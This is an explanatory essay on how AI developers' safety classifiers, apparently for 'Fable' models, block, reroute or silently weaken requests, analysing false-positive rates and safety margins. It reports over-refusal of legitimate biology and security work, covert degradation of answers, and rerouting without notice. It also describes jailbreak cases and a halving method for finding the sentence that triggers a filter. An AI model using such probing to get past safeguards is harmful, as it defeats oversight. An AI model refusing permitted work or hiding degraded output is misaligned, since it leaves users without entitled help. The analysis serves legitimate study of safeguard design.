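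### Three rates for one filter

A company could accurately report very different block rates for the same filter, depending on whether it counts sessions, all requests or requests on one topic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service handles 100,000 sessions of 20 requests each, or two million requests in total. In 4,000 of the sessions, the user asks one biology question, and the filter stops all of those questions and nothing else. It then interrupts 4% of sessions and stops 0.2% of all requests and 100% of biology questions.

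A fourth figure is the share of answers that come from the weaker model. When Anthropic's apps fall back to the weaker model, the conversation stays with it until the user switches back, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. If the biology question is typically the eleventh of the 20 and nobody switches back, the weaker model writes the last ten answers in each of those 4,000 sessions. That is 2% of all answers, ten times the share of requests that the filter stopped.

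The longer the session, the wider the gap between the rate per request and the rate per session. A filter that wrongly stops 0.05% of requests at random will interrupt about 5% of sessions that contain 100 requests, since 0.9995 to the power of 100 is about 0.951. Programmers who leave an agent working for hours can easily generate 100 requests. The 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured and the 5% ceiling for Fable 5 don't describe equally accurate filters, because Fable 5's blocks cluster in a few subjects, as the exam questions show. They could if the blocks fell at random and sessions were about that long.

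### What fell by 85%, and what fell by 60%

Anthropic has changed the filters several times since the launch, and the first change made them stricter. The company had suspended Fable 5 in June 2026 after the US government learned of a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. When the model returned on 1 July, it had a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how much more often.

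Anthropic loosened its biology filter in August. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, spelling out harmless uses, and took comments from experts inside and outside the company. It then retrained the classifier on new data and checked that it still reacted to harmful and dual-use requests (those that could serve good or bad ends). In Anthropic's own tests, this cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%. The change was meant to help people asking about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

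A month later, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the launch announcement for that model, used the same figure differently. It says the biology safeguards fire 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, whereas the August post had counted all biology-related fallbacks. Both could be right if nearly all biology fallbacks had been elementary questions. Otherwise, at least one description is imprecise. Neither post gives the original rate, so readers can't work out how many harmless questions the filter still stops.

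The cybersecurity figure has a similar problem. The Fable 5.1 announcement reports 60% fewer false positives in one place and around 60% fewer interventions per session for Claude Code users in another. These are different quantities. Suppose a filter intervenes 100 times over some number of sessions, 80 times wrongly and 20 times rightly, and the total then drops to 40. If the developer made the classifier more accurate, the 40 might consist of 20 wrongful blocks and 20 rightful ones. If the developer only raised the threshold, they might consist of 32 wrongful blocks and 8 rightful ones, with 12 more harmful requests getting through. The total could also fall because people whose work kept triggering the filter moved to another product, which would leave the filter as inaccurate as before.

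Part of the real drop came from a change of policy. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, and Fable 5 was not. Whether that reduces false positives depends on the definition. The Fable 5.1 system card defines them as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block". On that definition, blocking a security engineer who was checking her own code was never a false positive, because Anthropic intended to block her. Letting her through therefore reduces interventions without reducing false positives. If a false positive is any legitimate request that a filter treats as harmful, her request was one under the old policy, and the new policy fixed it. The second definition seems better for anyone who cares about users, but a developer can't measure false positives that way without knowing who the users are.

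The 60% reduction is relative to "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which had become stricter in July, so some of it may only undo that change. Still, Anthropic expects significantly fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch, and supports this with a test on a mixture of cybersecurity sessions from two older models. A language model picked out the purely defensive sessions, such as fixing known flaws or responding to a break-in. Fable 5.1's filter blocked far fewer of these than Fable 5's did, but more than the filters on Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The new filter also caught essentially all the harmful examples in Anthropic's coverage test and was about as hard for an automated attacker to get past as the old one, so the gain doesn't seem to come from simply letting more through.

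In an outside measurement from September, Artificial Analysis found that with Fable 5.1, fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens in its index. This is lower than the June figure of 8%, but it can't confirm further progress because the June figure counted tasks, not tokens. A task counts the same whether the fallback model writes one letter or ten pages, but ten pages contain far more tokens.

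Anthropic's guidance for Fable 5.2, the current version, advises users but gives no rates. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the cybersecurity and biology safeguards as strong. The help page on model switching, which also covers 5.2, tells users to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity and doesn't recommend the Fable models for professional biology research. The same page states that, as of September 2026, false positive rates were lowest in biology, frontier language model development, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competitor). This is background to a billing rule under which customers pay for requests in those categories even if the filter stops them before an answer begins. Biology's inclusion seems strange, since a large fraction of dual-use biology queries still trigger the filter. The list probably uses the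 narrower definition of a false positive, which doesn't count any professional whom Anthropic means to block.

### Who gets blocked most

Most false positives affect people whose work resembles misuse. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of essentially every session on his account, even when he typed "Hello", according to The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. The filter also reads memory and files, so it was presumably triggered by material about diseases there rather than by the greeting. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that the filter rerouted his routine work on detecting and investigating break-ins.

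The pattern began before Fable. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* counts over 30 reports of wrongful blocks on Claude Code's public tracker in April 2026. The complaints involved computational work on the structure of biological molecules, teaching material for security courses, and prompts in Russian.

The Russian case is a single complaint, but error rates could plausibly differ by language, and an average can hide this. Fable 5.1's 0.34% on claude.ai is an average over seven languages. If each language had the same number of prompts and all the refusals were in one language, its rate would be about 2.4%. Dialect can matter in the same way. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label a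 tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The people who labelled the training data had misjudged the dialect, and the classifiers learned their mistake. AI filters also learn from labelled examples and could pick up errors in the same way. The factor of two may not carry over to them, because the classifiers in the study looked for abuse on social media, not for weapons or hacking.

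### Why the true number is probably higher than the reports

Thirty complaints in a month is tiny for a product with so many users, but few people who are wrongly blocked will report it publicly. Most will reword the question, try a competitor or give up. Some never find out, because the notice is in a log they don't read. A virologist who knows that Fable hands her questions to a weaker model will stop asking Fable, so the fallback statistics will improve even though the filter hasn't changed.

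Complaints can also overstate the problem. People are more likely to post about a filter after a bad week with it than after a good one, and a determined attacker can pose as a frustrated researcher. These are reasons not to treat complaint counts as rates, but the people who stayed silent are still uncounted.

A developer could look for wrongly stopped requests by sampling what its filter stopped and having someone judge each one. Anthropic gave this as one reason for a rule, introduced with Fable 5, that it would keep all traffic for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations because Anthropic would have held copies of its secret questions. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began letting eligible business customers use the model without that retention. It is also building a system in which customers store the data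 themselves and, by default, carry out any human review. This protects customers' privacy, but the people who could correct the filter may never see the requests it wrongly stops for these customers.

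## Why do developers block requests they believe are probably harmless?

Many of Fable 5's wrongful blocks were deliberate. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it had set its cybersecurity classifiers to stop some requests it knew were likely to be harmless. It calls this band the safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

### Where the boundary goes

Imagine all cybersecurity requests on a line that runs from clearly harmful to clearly harmless. In July 2026, Anthropic divided that line into four parts:

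| Type of request | Examples | Intended response of Fable 5's filter |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a client's network to test it, writing exploits | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large share |
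| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

With a perfect classifier, a developer could draw the boundary just below the second row. Real classifiers misjudge some requests, and attackers reword theirs to look innocent, so the developer moves the boundary into the harmless part of the line. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and that the ones worth stopping normally score 60 or more. If the filter blocks at 60, a rewording that lowers a harmful request's score by 5 points can be enough to get it through. Blocking at 40 may force the attacker to lower the score by more than 20 points, but it also stops every harmless request that scores between 40 and 60.

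The margin also limits what an attacker gains from a small failure. In what Anthropic calls a minor jailbreak, a request from inside the margin gets past the filter, and the attacker obtains something that was very unlikely to be dangerous. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a class of them. Anthropic expects many minor jailbreaks and fewer of the serious kinds.

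The margin explains only some of the harmless requests that Fable 5 blocks. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems, do the things in the second row every day. Anthropic acknowledges that their work differs from a crime only in who is doing it and with whose permission. Since attackers are rare, most requests in that row probably come from professionals. Anthropic blocks these requests anyway until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts, and it treats virology and toxicology much the same way.

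### The case for blocking

Anthropic's first reason is the size of the possible harm. In August 2026, it wrote that Fable 5 could give a malicious user, such as someone developing a biological weapon, capabilities they could not find anywhere else. Two tests support part of this claim. In one, which Anthropic described at launch, models predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The model underlying Fable 5 beat specialised protein models without being trained for the task.

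The other test was a planning exercise with Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the results from Anthropic's system card. Pairs of biologists produced plans in 16 hours that expert graders thought would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. Nobody made anything dangerous in either test, and a written plan is far from a working weapon, but the exercise suggests that the model can replace some scarce expertise.

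A filter also can't rely on harmful requests looking harmful, because legitimate research can involve dangerous pathogens and toxins too. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came out of research on snake venom. Anthropic argues that skilled attackers use this overlap to pass off dangerous work as ordinary research. If so, a filter that stopped only openly dangerous requests would mostly catch careless attackers.

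In cybersecurity, serious misuse has already happened. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign that Anthropic disrupted, in which suspected state-backed attackers used Claude Code to try to break into roughly thirty organisations. According to the paper, criminal groups and hacktivists now run similar campaigns.

These are reasons to withhold the answer, but not necessarily to drop the request. After a drop, nothing further can go wrong, whereas a second check can release harmful content by mistake and a weaker model can still give some of it away. In the earlier example, where the weaker model's answer did a fifth as much damage as a leak, dropping beat fallback once the chance of harm passed about 4%. If a leak did 1,000,000 units of damage instead of 1,000, dropping would win above a chance of about 1 in 25,000. But if the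 weaker model couldn't help with the harmful task at all, fallback would be better at any probability. Anthropic's apps send flagged biology requests to Opus 5 on the grounds that it can't help a malicious user as much.

Finally, a strict filter lets a developer release a model sooner. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic went from considering all existing safeguards insufficient to releasing a model publicly in less than three months. Anthropic says waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. Mowshowitz defends the margin for this reason. Users complained about getting the weaker model 5% of the time, but he thinks the practical alternative was getting it 100% of the time. His argument is a good answer to programmers, who get a better model for almost everything. Biologists gain little from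 the early release, but they keep the model they had before.

### Launch, suspension and return

Before Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, outside testers had found its cybersecurity filter hard to bypass. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports that about 100,000 attempts in a public bug bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws, produced two jailbreaks for simple tasks and no universal one. Within a few hours, the UK's AI Security Institute had a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days, it could get the model to take several malicious steps in a row, but not to complete a long attack. But Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, complained that Fable refused even to read a blog post.

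Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

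Anthropic believed the researchers had only reached the safety margin. It tried the same tasks on other models, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry. It also said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process based on technical facts. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so the public account of how serious the bypass was comes mostly from Anthropic.

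The company trained a new classifier against the technique anyway, knowing that it would flag more harmless requests during routine coding. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The controls ended on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day. In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, commerce secretary Howard Lutnick described the process as working with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

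If Anthropic's account is right, the margin worked, because the researchers got past the filter but got nothing that weaker models couldn't provide. The government saw it as a breach, and Anthropic responded by blocking more. That is a problem for the whole approach, because a margin can absorb small failures only if people accept that they will happen. If every leak leads to a stricter filter, the developer adds a second margin around the first and blocks more harmless requests.

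### What the critics say

Security staff argue that blocking their work harms other people as well as the user. If a filter stops an engineer from finding a flaw, the flaw stays open for whoever finds it next, so the harm from a wrongful block (B in the earlier formulas) should include any break-in that results. Anthropic accepts much of this argument and endorses the security profession's long-held view that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers. Yet in July it was still blocking a large share of low-risk dual-use requests, the category that includes finding flaws other tools can already find.

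Anthropic replied in part that defenders could use an Opus model or apply for verified access. It went further in September, when it changed its policy to let Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form in which software runs. Defenders usually have their own source code, while attackers often have only the compiled program, so this rule separates the two groups better than the wording of a request can. However, it still blocks defenders who have to check a program without its source code.

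Biologists have no comparable dividing line. Even after Anthropic loosened its restrictions in August, it said that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Another complaint is that determined attackers will use something else. Anyone who downloads a model with public weights can run it without a filter, and Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media that safeguards like Fable's are "speed bumps rather than barricades". If an attacker can get 90% of the help elsewhere, blocking the request prevents only a tenth of the harm. The threshold then rises from about 0.01 to 0.09, as it did in the earlier case where later action undid 90% of a leak. But if legitimate users can also recover 90% of what they lose by going elsewhere, B falls from 10 to 1 and the threshold returns to about 0.01. Unfiltered models therefore weaken the case for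 a margin only to the extent that attackers can use them more easily than legitimate users can. Attackers probably can, since they aren't limited to approved software as the staff of a hospital or bank are.

This objection is also weaker for abilities that no other model has yet. Around the time of the launch, Anthropic predicted that other companies could release models of this class with fewer protections within six to twelve months. If so, strict filters provide only temporary protection, which should shrink as rivals catch up. That protection is also less useful if the people who are supposed to fix flaws in the meantime can't get the best tool for finding them.

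Critics' best example comes from Anthropic's own tests, which showed that the filter had been restricting access to something widely available. The company itself proposes to rate the severity of jailbreaks by what an attacker gains over existing tools. Its draft scale uses the example of Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021 would have been serious if no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. By Anthropic's account, the June technique offered little or no gain over other models, but the company still blocked it.

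Government pressure is the obvious explanation, but developers also face a technical difficulty. A filter on requests has to act before the model has examined the code, when nobody knows what kind of flaw it will find. A filter on answers would need information about what every other model could have found. Falling back to a weaker model avoids some of this problem, because the user still gets whatever that model can do. The objection to blocking is strongest when the filter drops the content, because that also withholds the part that was available elsewhere.

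### Is loosening easier than tightening?

People who favour starting strict often argue that a developer can relax a filter later, but can't tighten it in time once something has leaked. With Fable 5, tightening was faster than loosening. Anthropic had a stricter cybersecurity classifier ready within 18 days of the export controls, while loosening the biology filter took 59 days from the launch. A developer can make a filter stricter in minutes by lowering its threshold, but loosening it safely takes the kind of rewriting, retraining and checking that Anthropic did before August.

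Nobody can take back a leaked answer, and how much this matters depends on how long the answer stays dangerous. Attackers may exploit a software flaw before defenders patch it, but the flaw loses most of its value to them afterwards. Instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous could stay useful for decades. The irreversibility of leaks is therefore a better argument for strictness in biology than in much of cybersecurity.

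Developers have a strong incentive to keep the margin wide. A wrongful block usually leads to a complaint and perhaps a cancelled subscription, but a leak can do a developer far more harm. Anthropic has known since June that even a minor leak can take its best model off the market for 19 days. It has still loosened its filters twice, in August and September, which is evidence against the idea that loosening is always put off. But its public explanations of the margin don't set a target error rate or a date, so outsiders can't tell whether it is behind schedule.

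Releasing the model sooner also becomes a weaker reason for the blocks as time passes. A better biology filter would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months, and six months have now passed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* states that Opus models still answer many biology and cybersecurity queries. Only the danger itself could still justify the blocks on professional biology.

Each new model can also restart the process. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider margin because of its greater cybersecurity skills, so people who always need the newest model may never leave the strict phase. Anthropic still reported fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch, so the restart was only partial. A wider margin can still produce fewer false positives if the classifier has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, because fewer harmless requests then receive doubtful scores.

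### Answering the safe part of the question

A developer can also train the model to give a partial answer. OpenAI did this with GPT-5, using a method called safe-completion training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests for the same information about the electrical circuit for setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3, an earlier OpenAI model that had learned either to comply or to refuse, answered the more technically worded request in full and refused the blunter one. GPT-5 withheld the figures even when the request was technically worded. Its answer explained what was left out, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and included an offer to draft a checklist for suppliers.

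The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples to consult a written policy and choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives reasons and alternatives. In the second, it produces answers and receives a reward for each one:

r = h × s

Here h is how helpful the answer is and s is how safe it is, each scored from 0 to 1. With invented scores, a complete but dangerous answer might get 1 × 0 = 0, a bare refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a general answer with useful pointers 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The model therefore learns to help as far as it can without breaking the policy. If the user states a clear intention to do harm, the policy still calls for a refusal.

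Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in this part of the training, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest, and its safe answers were more helpful. Human reviewers compared 2,000 pairs of answers. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe and 87% of the other version's. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and the other answer more helpful in 30%. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the two versions were equally safe, and the safe-completion version scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

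Its unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful. The difference was largest between the released models on the biology prompts, where 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the training may not account for the whole difference.

A safe completion would probably be enough for the nurse with the oleander question. It could explain how the toxin acts on the heart and how long to monitor the patient, but leave out the lethal dose. A licensed pyrotechnician who needs the actual figures gets a checklist instead, which is better than a bare refusal but still a false positive. The helpfulness scores partly obscure this, because an answer can earn three points out of four for good alternatives without containing what the user asked for. The main test used ordinary ChatGPT traffic, so it provides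 little evidence about attackers who patiently collect a dangerous answer in safe-looking pieces.

Later researchers have extended the idea but have not settled on one successor. SafeSteer (2025) adjusts a model's internal activity while it writes, pushing the answer towards safe content for each category of harm. *ALTSTEER* (2026) tries to make refusals more useful by adding explanations and constructive alternatives. This helps a wrongly blocked user find another route, but it does not reduce the number of wrongful blocks, because it does not change which requests the model refuses.

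None of these methods removes the need for a separate filter. They work inside the model, so a jailbreak that succeeds against the model can defeat them too. OpenAI still runs additional checks on biology and cybersecurity requests.

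## What happens when a flagged request goes to a weaker model, and must the user be told?

A separate filter can also send a flagged request to a model that is less able to do harm, so the user still gets part of an answer. This fallback is now the usual response in Anthropic's own apps. What a wrongly flagged user loses depends on how much weaker the second model is and whether the user finds out that the model has changed.

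### Fallback in Anthropic's apps

When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 or Fable 5.1, the app reruns the request on an Opus model in the same conversation and shows the notice and label described earlier. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the replacement is currently Opus 5 for biology and chemistry, and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity.

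Flagged requests to the Opus models also go to weaker models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that flagged biology requests to Opus 5.5 go to Opus 5, and flagged cybersecurity requests to either model go to Opus 4.8. Opus 5 has no fallback for biology because Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable 5 at the long research projects that concern the company most. If the replacement model's filter also blocks the request, the user has to edit the message and try again.

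Users can turn off automatic switching to a weaker model. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user decides whether to reword it or send it to the weaker model. This suits someone who would rather reword a request several times than accept a weaker answer, but it would only slow down the nurse with the oleander question.

### What developers have to set up

By default, a flagged request sent through Claude's API, the interface for other software, returns a refusal with a category and a short explanation. Another model tries the request only if the developer has set up a retry. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes several ways to do this. The easiest is a single setting that makes Anthropic's servers retry the request on the model the company recommends for that category. Developers can instead list up to three replacement models, or build the retry into their own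 software. Only this last option works for Haiku 5.5 and for requests that customers submit in large batches.

The category determines whether there is a replacement model and whether the customer pays for the blocked attempt. For Fable 5.1 the rules are:

| What the classifier suspects | Replacement model | Charge if the block comes before any output |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber harm | Opus 4.8 | No |
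| Biological harm | Opus 5 | Yes |
| Frontier language model development | An Opus model | Yes |
| Extraction of the model's internal reasoning | None recommended | Yes |
| Other harms under the usage policy | Not specified | No |

Anthropic treats requests to reproduce the model's internal reasoning as a form of distillation. Honest developers can trigger the distillation filter by asking the model to fill in a field for its private notes before it answers. Anthropic advises them to change the prompt instead of retrying, and the model can still briefly explain its answer. The help page for Fable 5 lists distillation among the requests that fall back to a weaker model, which contradicts both the developer documentation and the help page for Opus 5.

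A filter can also block an answer that is partly written. If there is no fallback model, Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text. If there is a fallback and the app receives the answer word by word, the second model continues from where the first stopped, and a marker in the data shows where the switch happened. If the app instead waits for the complete answer, Anthropic leaves out the first model's text and the second model starts again.

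For about an hour after a fallback, further requests in the same conversation go straight to the replacement model, as long as they still have fallback turned on. This avoids an attempt that the filter would probably block again. These later answers carry no marker, because no model refused those requests. A developer whose software checks only for the marker would wrongly conclude that the stronger model was answering again. However, a separate field in each response names the model that answered.

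### Who pays for a blocked request

If the filter stops an answer partway through, the customer pays for the input and the text already written, whatever the category. The customer also pays for the fallback answer at the second model's rates, though Anthropic usually gives a credit for the cost of loading the conversation into that model's cache.

Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* gives Fable 5's launch price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, before discounts, a biologist who submits 100,000 tokens of lab notes and is blocked before any answer appears pays $1, then pays Opus 5's rate for the same notes. A programmer who submits 100,000 tokens of code and is blocked at the same point by the cybersecurity filter pays nothing for the first attempt. If the block comes after 2,000 tokens of answer, each pays $1.10 for the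 blocked attempt.

Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its filters. It is a weak deterrent to anyone with money, because 10,000 probes of 1,000 tokens each cost $100. Honest customers pay the same rate when the filter is wrong. Anthropic justifies this in its help pages by citing the low rates of false positives mentioned earlier, but its developer documentation refers to a low volume of them. A filter could wrongly block most of the legitimate requests in a small field and still make few mistakes overall.

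### OpenAI's rerouting in February 2026

OpenAI used fallback earlier in the year, with less warning. GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers, was the first that OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers monitored traffic for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to the older GPT-5.2.

Some users discovered on their own that their requests had been rerouted. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a paying customer says the tool suddenly became slower and felt different on 12 February. The customer turned on detailed logs, which listed GPT-5.2 as the model that had answered. The rerouting later returned, though the customer had by then verified their identity with OpenAI. A commenter under a Hacker News post by usefulposter said a bug, since fixed, had wrongly flagged some people. In the OpenAI forum thread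 *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, another user complained that false alarms about cybersecurity were locking people out.

OpenAI acknowledged that it might flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. At the time, only the newest test version of its command-line tool showed a notice, and the company promised notices in its other products within days. So for at least part of February, OpenAI was rerouting requests from people who had no easy way to find out. By late April, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) described notices in both the command-line tool and the app, and counted dozens of false-positive reports on the product's public tracker.

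Repeated flags could also extend the rerouting to a user's whole account, Vaughan explains, sending every request to the weaker model until the user verified their identity or the restriction ended. Under Anthropic's version, a new conversation starts with the stronger model again. OpenAI said it intended to switch to checking individual requests in most cases.

OpenAI has since relied more on other responses. With GPT-5.6 it introduced the extra check described earlier, during which users may choose to retry with a weaker model. OpenAI says this check will not switch models silently. For the API, OpenAI now describes error codes and temporary loss of access, and does not mention rerouting. But it may not have abandoned rerouting, since in August an OpenAI troubleshooting page for vetted security professionals still listed a message that a request had gone to a fallback model.

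OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September, so that it can refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Neither that post nor OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions telling those users. They will see each refusal, but they may think the model responds that way to everyone and never learn that a colleague who isn't flagged gets an answer to the same question.

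### How much a wrongly flagged user can recover

Fallback does well on timing and survival, as the nurse's case showed. Notice is less certain, because Anthropic's notices appear only in its own products. If the nurse uses an app that her hospital built on the API, Anthropic sends the hospital's software the name of the model that answered, but the programmers decide whether to show it to her and may have seen no reason to. She would then judge the answer by the reputation of the stronger model, which didn't write it.

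Fallback's main weakness is that a mistaken flag is hard to reverse. If the user switches back to the stronger model, the same filter checks the conversation again, and reporting the mistake helps only later users. For a user who needs the stronger model, the only advantage of fallback over a drop is an answer from the weaker model in the meantime.

### When the model changes halfway through a long task

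A filter may flag a step when an agent is hours into a job. That one flag can change the model for all the remaining steps, and the person who started the job may not be watching.

Anthropic's revised system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports the effect on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. A filter fired in 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the attempt. Mythos 5, the same underlying model without those filters, scored 88.0%, compared with 84.3% for Fable 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8 working alone. Fable 5 therefore kept only 1.6 points of Mythos 5's 5.3-point lead over Opus 4.8, even though no filter fired in nearly four fifths of its attempts.

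Fable 5 would have scored about 86.9% if the interrupted attempts had been typical and had gone as well as Opus 4.8's attempts usually do. It may have scored lower because Opus 4.8 is bad at continuing another model's half-finished work, or because the filter interrupted the tasks that Opus 4.8 finds hardest. Anthropic ran Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 only 445 times each, so a gap of this size could also be due to chance.

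The effect varies a lot with the type of work. On SWE-bench Pro, in which models fix problems in real software, Fable 5 scored 80% and Mythos 5 scored 80.3%. But Anthropic didn't report a separate Fable 5 score for ProgramBench, in which models rebuild a program from its compiled form, because the cybersecurity classifiers block that type of task altogether.

A handover could go badly for practical reasons. When a streamed answer breaks off, the second model receives the first model's text but not its reasoning, so it may have no record of the approaches the first model considered and rejected. Anthropic also tells developers to remove, before the next step, any calls the first model had just made to the customer's own tools.

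Agents often start other agents, but the retry setting doesn't carry over to requests that a tool makes while it runs. A helper agent can therefore return a refusal while the main agent carries on. Since a refusal doesn't register as an error, Anthropic advises developers to count refusals and fallback answers separately and to set an alarm for the difference between the two counts.

If a user turns switching off, a job flagged at 1 a.m. stays paused until morning. Most people would probably accept the weaker model for a first draft of a report, which somebody will read anyway. But if the job is to change a company's live database, a pause seems much better than eight hours of work by a model that nobody chose.

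### The safeguard that Fable 5's users couldn't see

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with one exception to visible fallback, a silent safeguard. It covered work such as building systems that train frontier models across many machines, or designing specialised chips. Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky models without comparable safeguards.

The original system card, which Willison (2026) quotes, gave three examples of how the safeguard could weaken Fable 5's answers:

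- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives, for instance by adding an instruction that the user doesn't see.
- Steering vectors alter the model's internal activity while it writes, pushing the answer in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning retrains a small part of the model, or a small addition to it, to change how it behaves.

Anthropic expected the affected 0.03% of traffic to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Its revised card adds that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, and what the company calls apparent distress, in running copies of Mythos 5. The company found no increase in apparent distress with the version it launched.

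The critics' most practical objection came from Ready, a developer who runs a small travel website. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) points out that ordinary companies now train their own models, for example to rank search results. When Claude gives such a company bad advice, the cause may be Claude's confusion, a problem with no solution, or a hidden restriction. The company can't tell which, so it doesn't know whether to rephrase the request or take the work to another model. People whose requests the safeguard never touched face the same doubt.

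Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters even if they annoyed people. In Interconnects, he asked why it hadn't used a visible filter here, and suspected that the company was protecting its lead. Goldman quotes similar suspicions from Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, who called the policy "secret sabotage". This objection is about whom the rule serves, so making the restriction visible does not answer it. Willison welcomed the later change but thought Anthropic should have dropped the whole category.

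Hidden weakening also undermines outside testing. Lambert noted that the public might not get the scores Anthropic had published for Fable 5, since filters would send some prompts to Opus 4.8. Testers can correct for a visible fallback, as Vals AI did with its two sets of scores, but not for a change they can't detect. An outsider who tested how well Fable 5 does AI research would have measured the weakened version and reported a score that was too low. Anthropic gives some external evaluators less restricted versions of its models, but everyone else must test the public version. Tests of AI research ability matter for safety as well as for customers, because people use them to judge how close AI is to automating its own development.

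Anthropic apologised the day after the launch and chose a visible fallback to Opus 4.8 as the replacement. By 11 June it had revised the system card to match. Lambert added a note to his article praising the quick change, but said it didn't fully repair the broken trust.

### Why a hidden filter can be narrower

Anthropic argues that attackers can probe a visible safeguard. For example, if one sentence in a 64-sentence prompt triggers the fallback, an attacker can send half of the prompt, see whether the fallback appears, and keep halving the part that triggers it. Six attempts are enough to find the sentence, and the attacker can then reword it.

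If the filter quietly weakens answers, the attacker has to judge whether each one is worse than it should be. That takes expertise and repeated trials, because a model's answers vary in quality anyway. A hidden filter can therefore work with a narrower safety margin. When Anthropic reversed its decision, it warned that the visible version would produce more false positives while the company improved the classifiers.

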